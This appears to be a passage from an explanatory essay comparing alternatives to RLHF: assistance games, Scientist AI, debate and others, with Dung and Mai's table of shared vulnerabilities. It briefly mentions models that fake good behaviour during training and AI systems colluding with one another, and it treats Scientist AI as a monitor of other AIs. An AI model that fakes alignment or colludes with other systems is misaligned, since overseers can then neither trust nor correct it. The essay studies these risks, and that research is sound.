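In an assistance game, the system starts out uncertain about what its user wants, and finding out is part of its task. Suppose an assistant estimates a 60% chance that a user wants a file deleted. Deleting it is worth 10 if the user does and −20 if not, and asking first reduces the value by 1. Deleting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, while asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$. At 98% confidence, deleting is worth 9.4 and asking 8.8, so the assistant deletes the file without asking. An RLHF policy instead learns to maximize one fixed estimate of what people like, and its objective includes no incentive to ask when that estimate is unreliable.

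The calculation needs a list of things the user might want and a model of how the user behaves, and both are hard to write down for open conversation. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant this way to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, and it reduced the number of actions they had to take. The method succeeded there, but Minecraft is a far narrower setting than a chatbot's. None of the nine recipes compared earlier includes an assistance game. Spizzirri also objects to the assumption that a person's values form a single consistent scale. If liberty and safety have no common measure, learning more about the user won't reveal the correct way to trade one against the other.

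Scientist AI avoids training a system to pursue goals at all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes two parts, one that forms theories that might explain the available observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. If asked whether a drug is safe, the system would weigh every plausible theory by the evidence for it instead of giving the answer a rater would like. It could also act as a guard, estimating the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm.

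Bengio and colleagues published the proposal in February 2025, so nobody could have chosen it over RLHF in 2022. Their long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch, which would give up much of what developers have already built. Dung and Mai predict that such systems will be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but none of the nine recipes uses it.

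### Whether the alternatives would fail in the same ways

An alternative could be worth having even if it works no better than RLHF, as long as it fails at different times. If three safety methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, that figure is 10%, the same as for one method alone.

In October 2025, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques by whether each would be vulnerable to seven general problems. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five: extreme or sudden gains in ability, models that learn early to fake good behavior, bad behavior that spreads beyond the narrow area where it was trained, tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and good behavior that doesn't carry over to new situations. They did not judge it vulnerable to the other two, which were collusion between AI systems and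 a cost too high for developers to accept.

| Technique | How it works | RLHF's five problems it shares | Is the cost acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A model replaces the human judge | 5 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may outdo it | 5 | Yes |
| Debate | Models argue before a judge | 4 | Unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal activity | 2 | Yes |
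| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a new model learns from the result | 1 | No |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 0, with 1 unclear | No |

On this analysis, AI feedback, the most widely used substitute for human judges, adds little protection. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to the shared sequence of pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning. According to their table, combining debate with representation engineering would leave only poor generalization unaddressed, and they recommend more research on this combination.

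The table's entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call their analysis exploratory. The yes-or-no entries don't show how likely or how bad a failure would be, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. For example, it lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that both could occur. The analysis gives a reason to study methods that don't resemble RLHF, but it can't show that any of them works.

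### Neglected or not good enough

The low uptake of alternatives to RLHF has two plausible explanations. RLHF may have attracted the money, software and benchmarks, so its rivals never had a fair chance to improve. Or the rivals may have been untested, more expensive or weaker, and developers were right not to adopt them.

Existing comparisons give only partial evidence on whether better methods than RLHF were available and passed over. Kenton's team compared debate with AI feedback rather than human feedback. They used the same model and judge for both, but the task was mathematics, where developers can use an answer key. Korbak's team matched the training data but left out reinforcement learning. Tice's team applied the same post-training to every model, so their results show what the documents add, not whether they could replace RLHF. None of these studies matched the years of tuning that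 RLHF has received. Counts of papers or grants would measure how much attention each method got, but a method can attract little attention because it looks unpromising.

Google DeepMind's experience with midtraining fits both explanations. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how a team there added documents about good traits to the training of Gemini 3 Flash. The team spent many weeks without positive results and often saw severe losses of ability. Results on most of its safety tests eventually improved, after the team started from an earlier version of the model and rewrote the documents to remove repetitive patterns. A less patient team would have concluded that the method didn't work. But ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations improved results on all the safety tests with less trouble, so a developer with limited time had a good reason to choose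 it.

A method's cost also depends partly on which methods were adopted earlier. AI feedback is cheap because it reuses the machinery of RLHF, and Scientist AI is expensive partly because nobody has built the equivalent for it. Later adopters benefit from earlier ones in the same way in Arthur's model, and this benefit may be steering developers toward methods that share RLHF's weaknesses. But as Liebowitz and Margolis point out, avoiding a switching cost isn't by itself a mistake. Dung and Mai argue that private companies are unlikely to accept a large loss of capability while competing with one another, and suggest public funding for methods that require such a loss. This competitive pressure would exist even if RLHF had never had an early lead.
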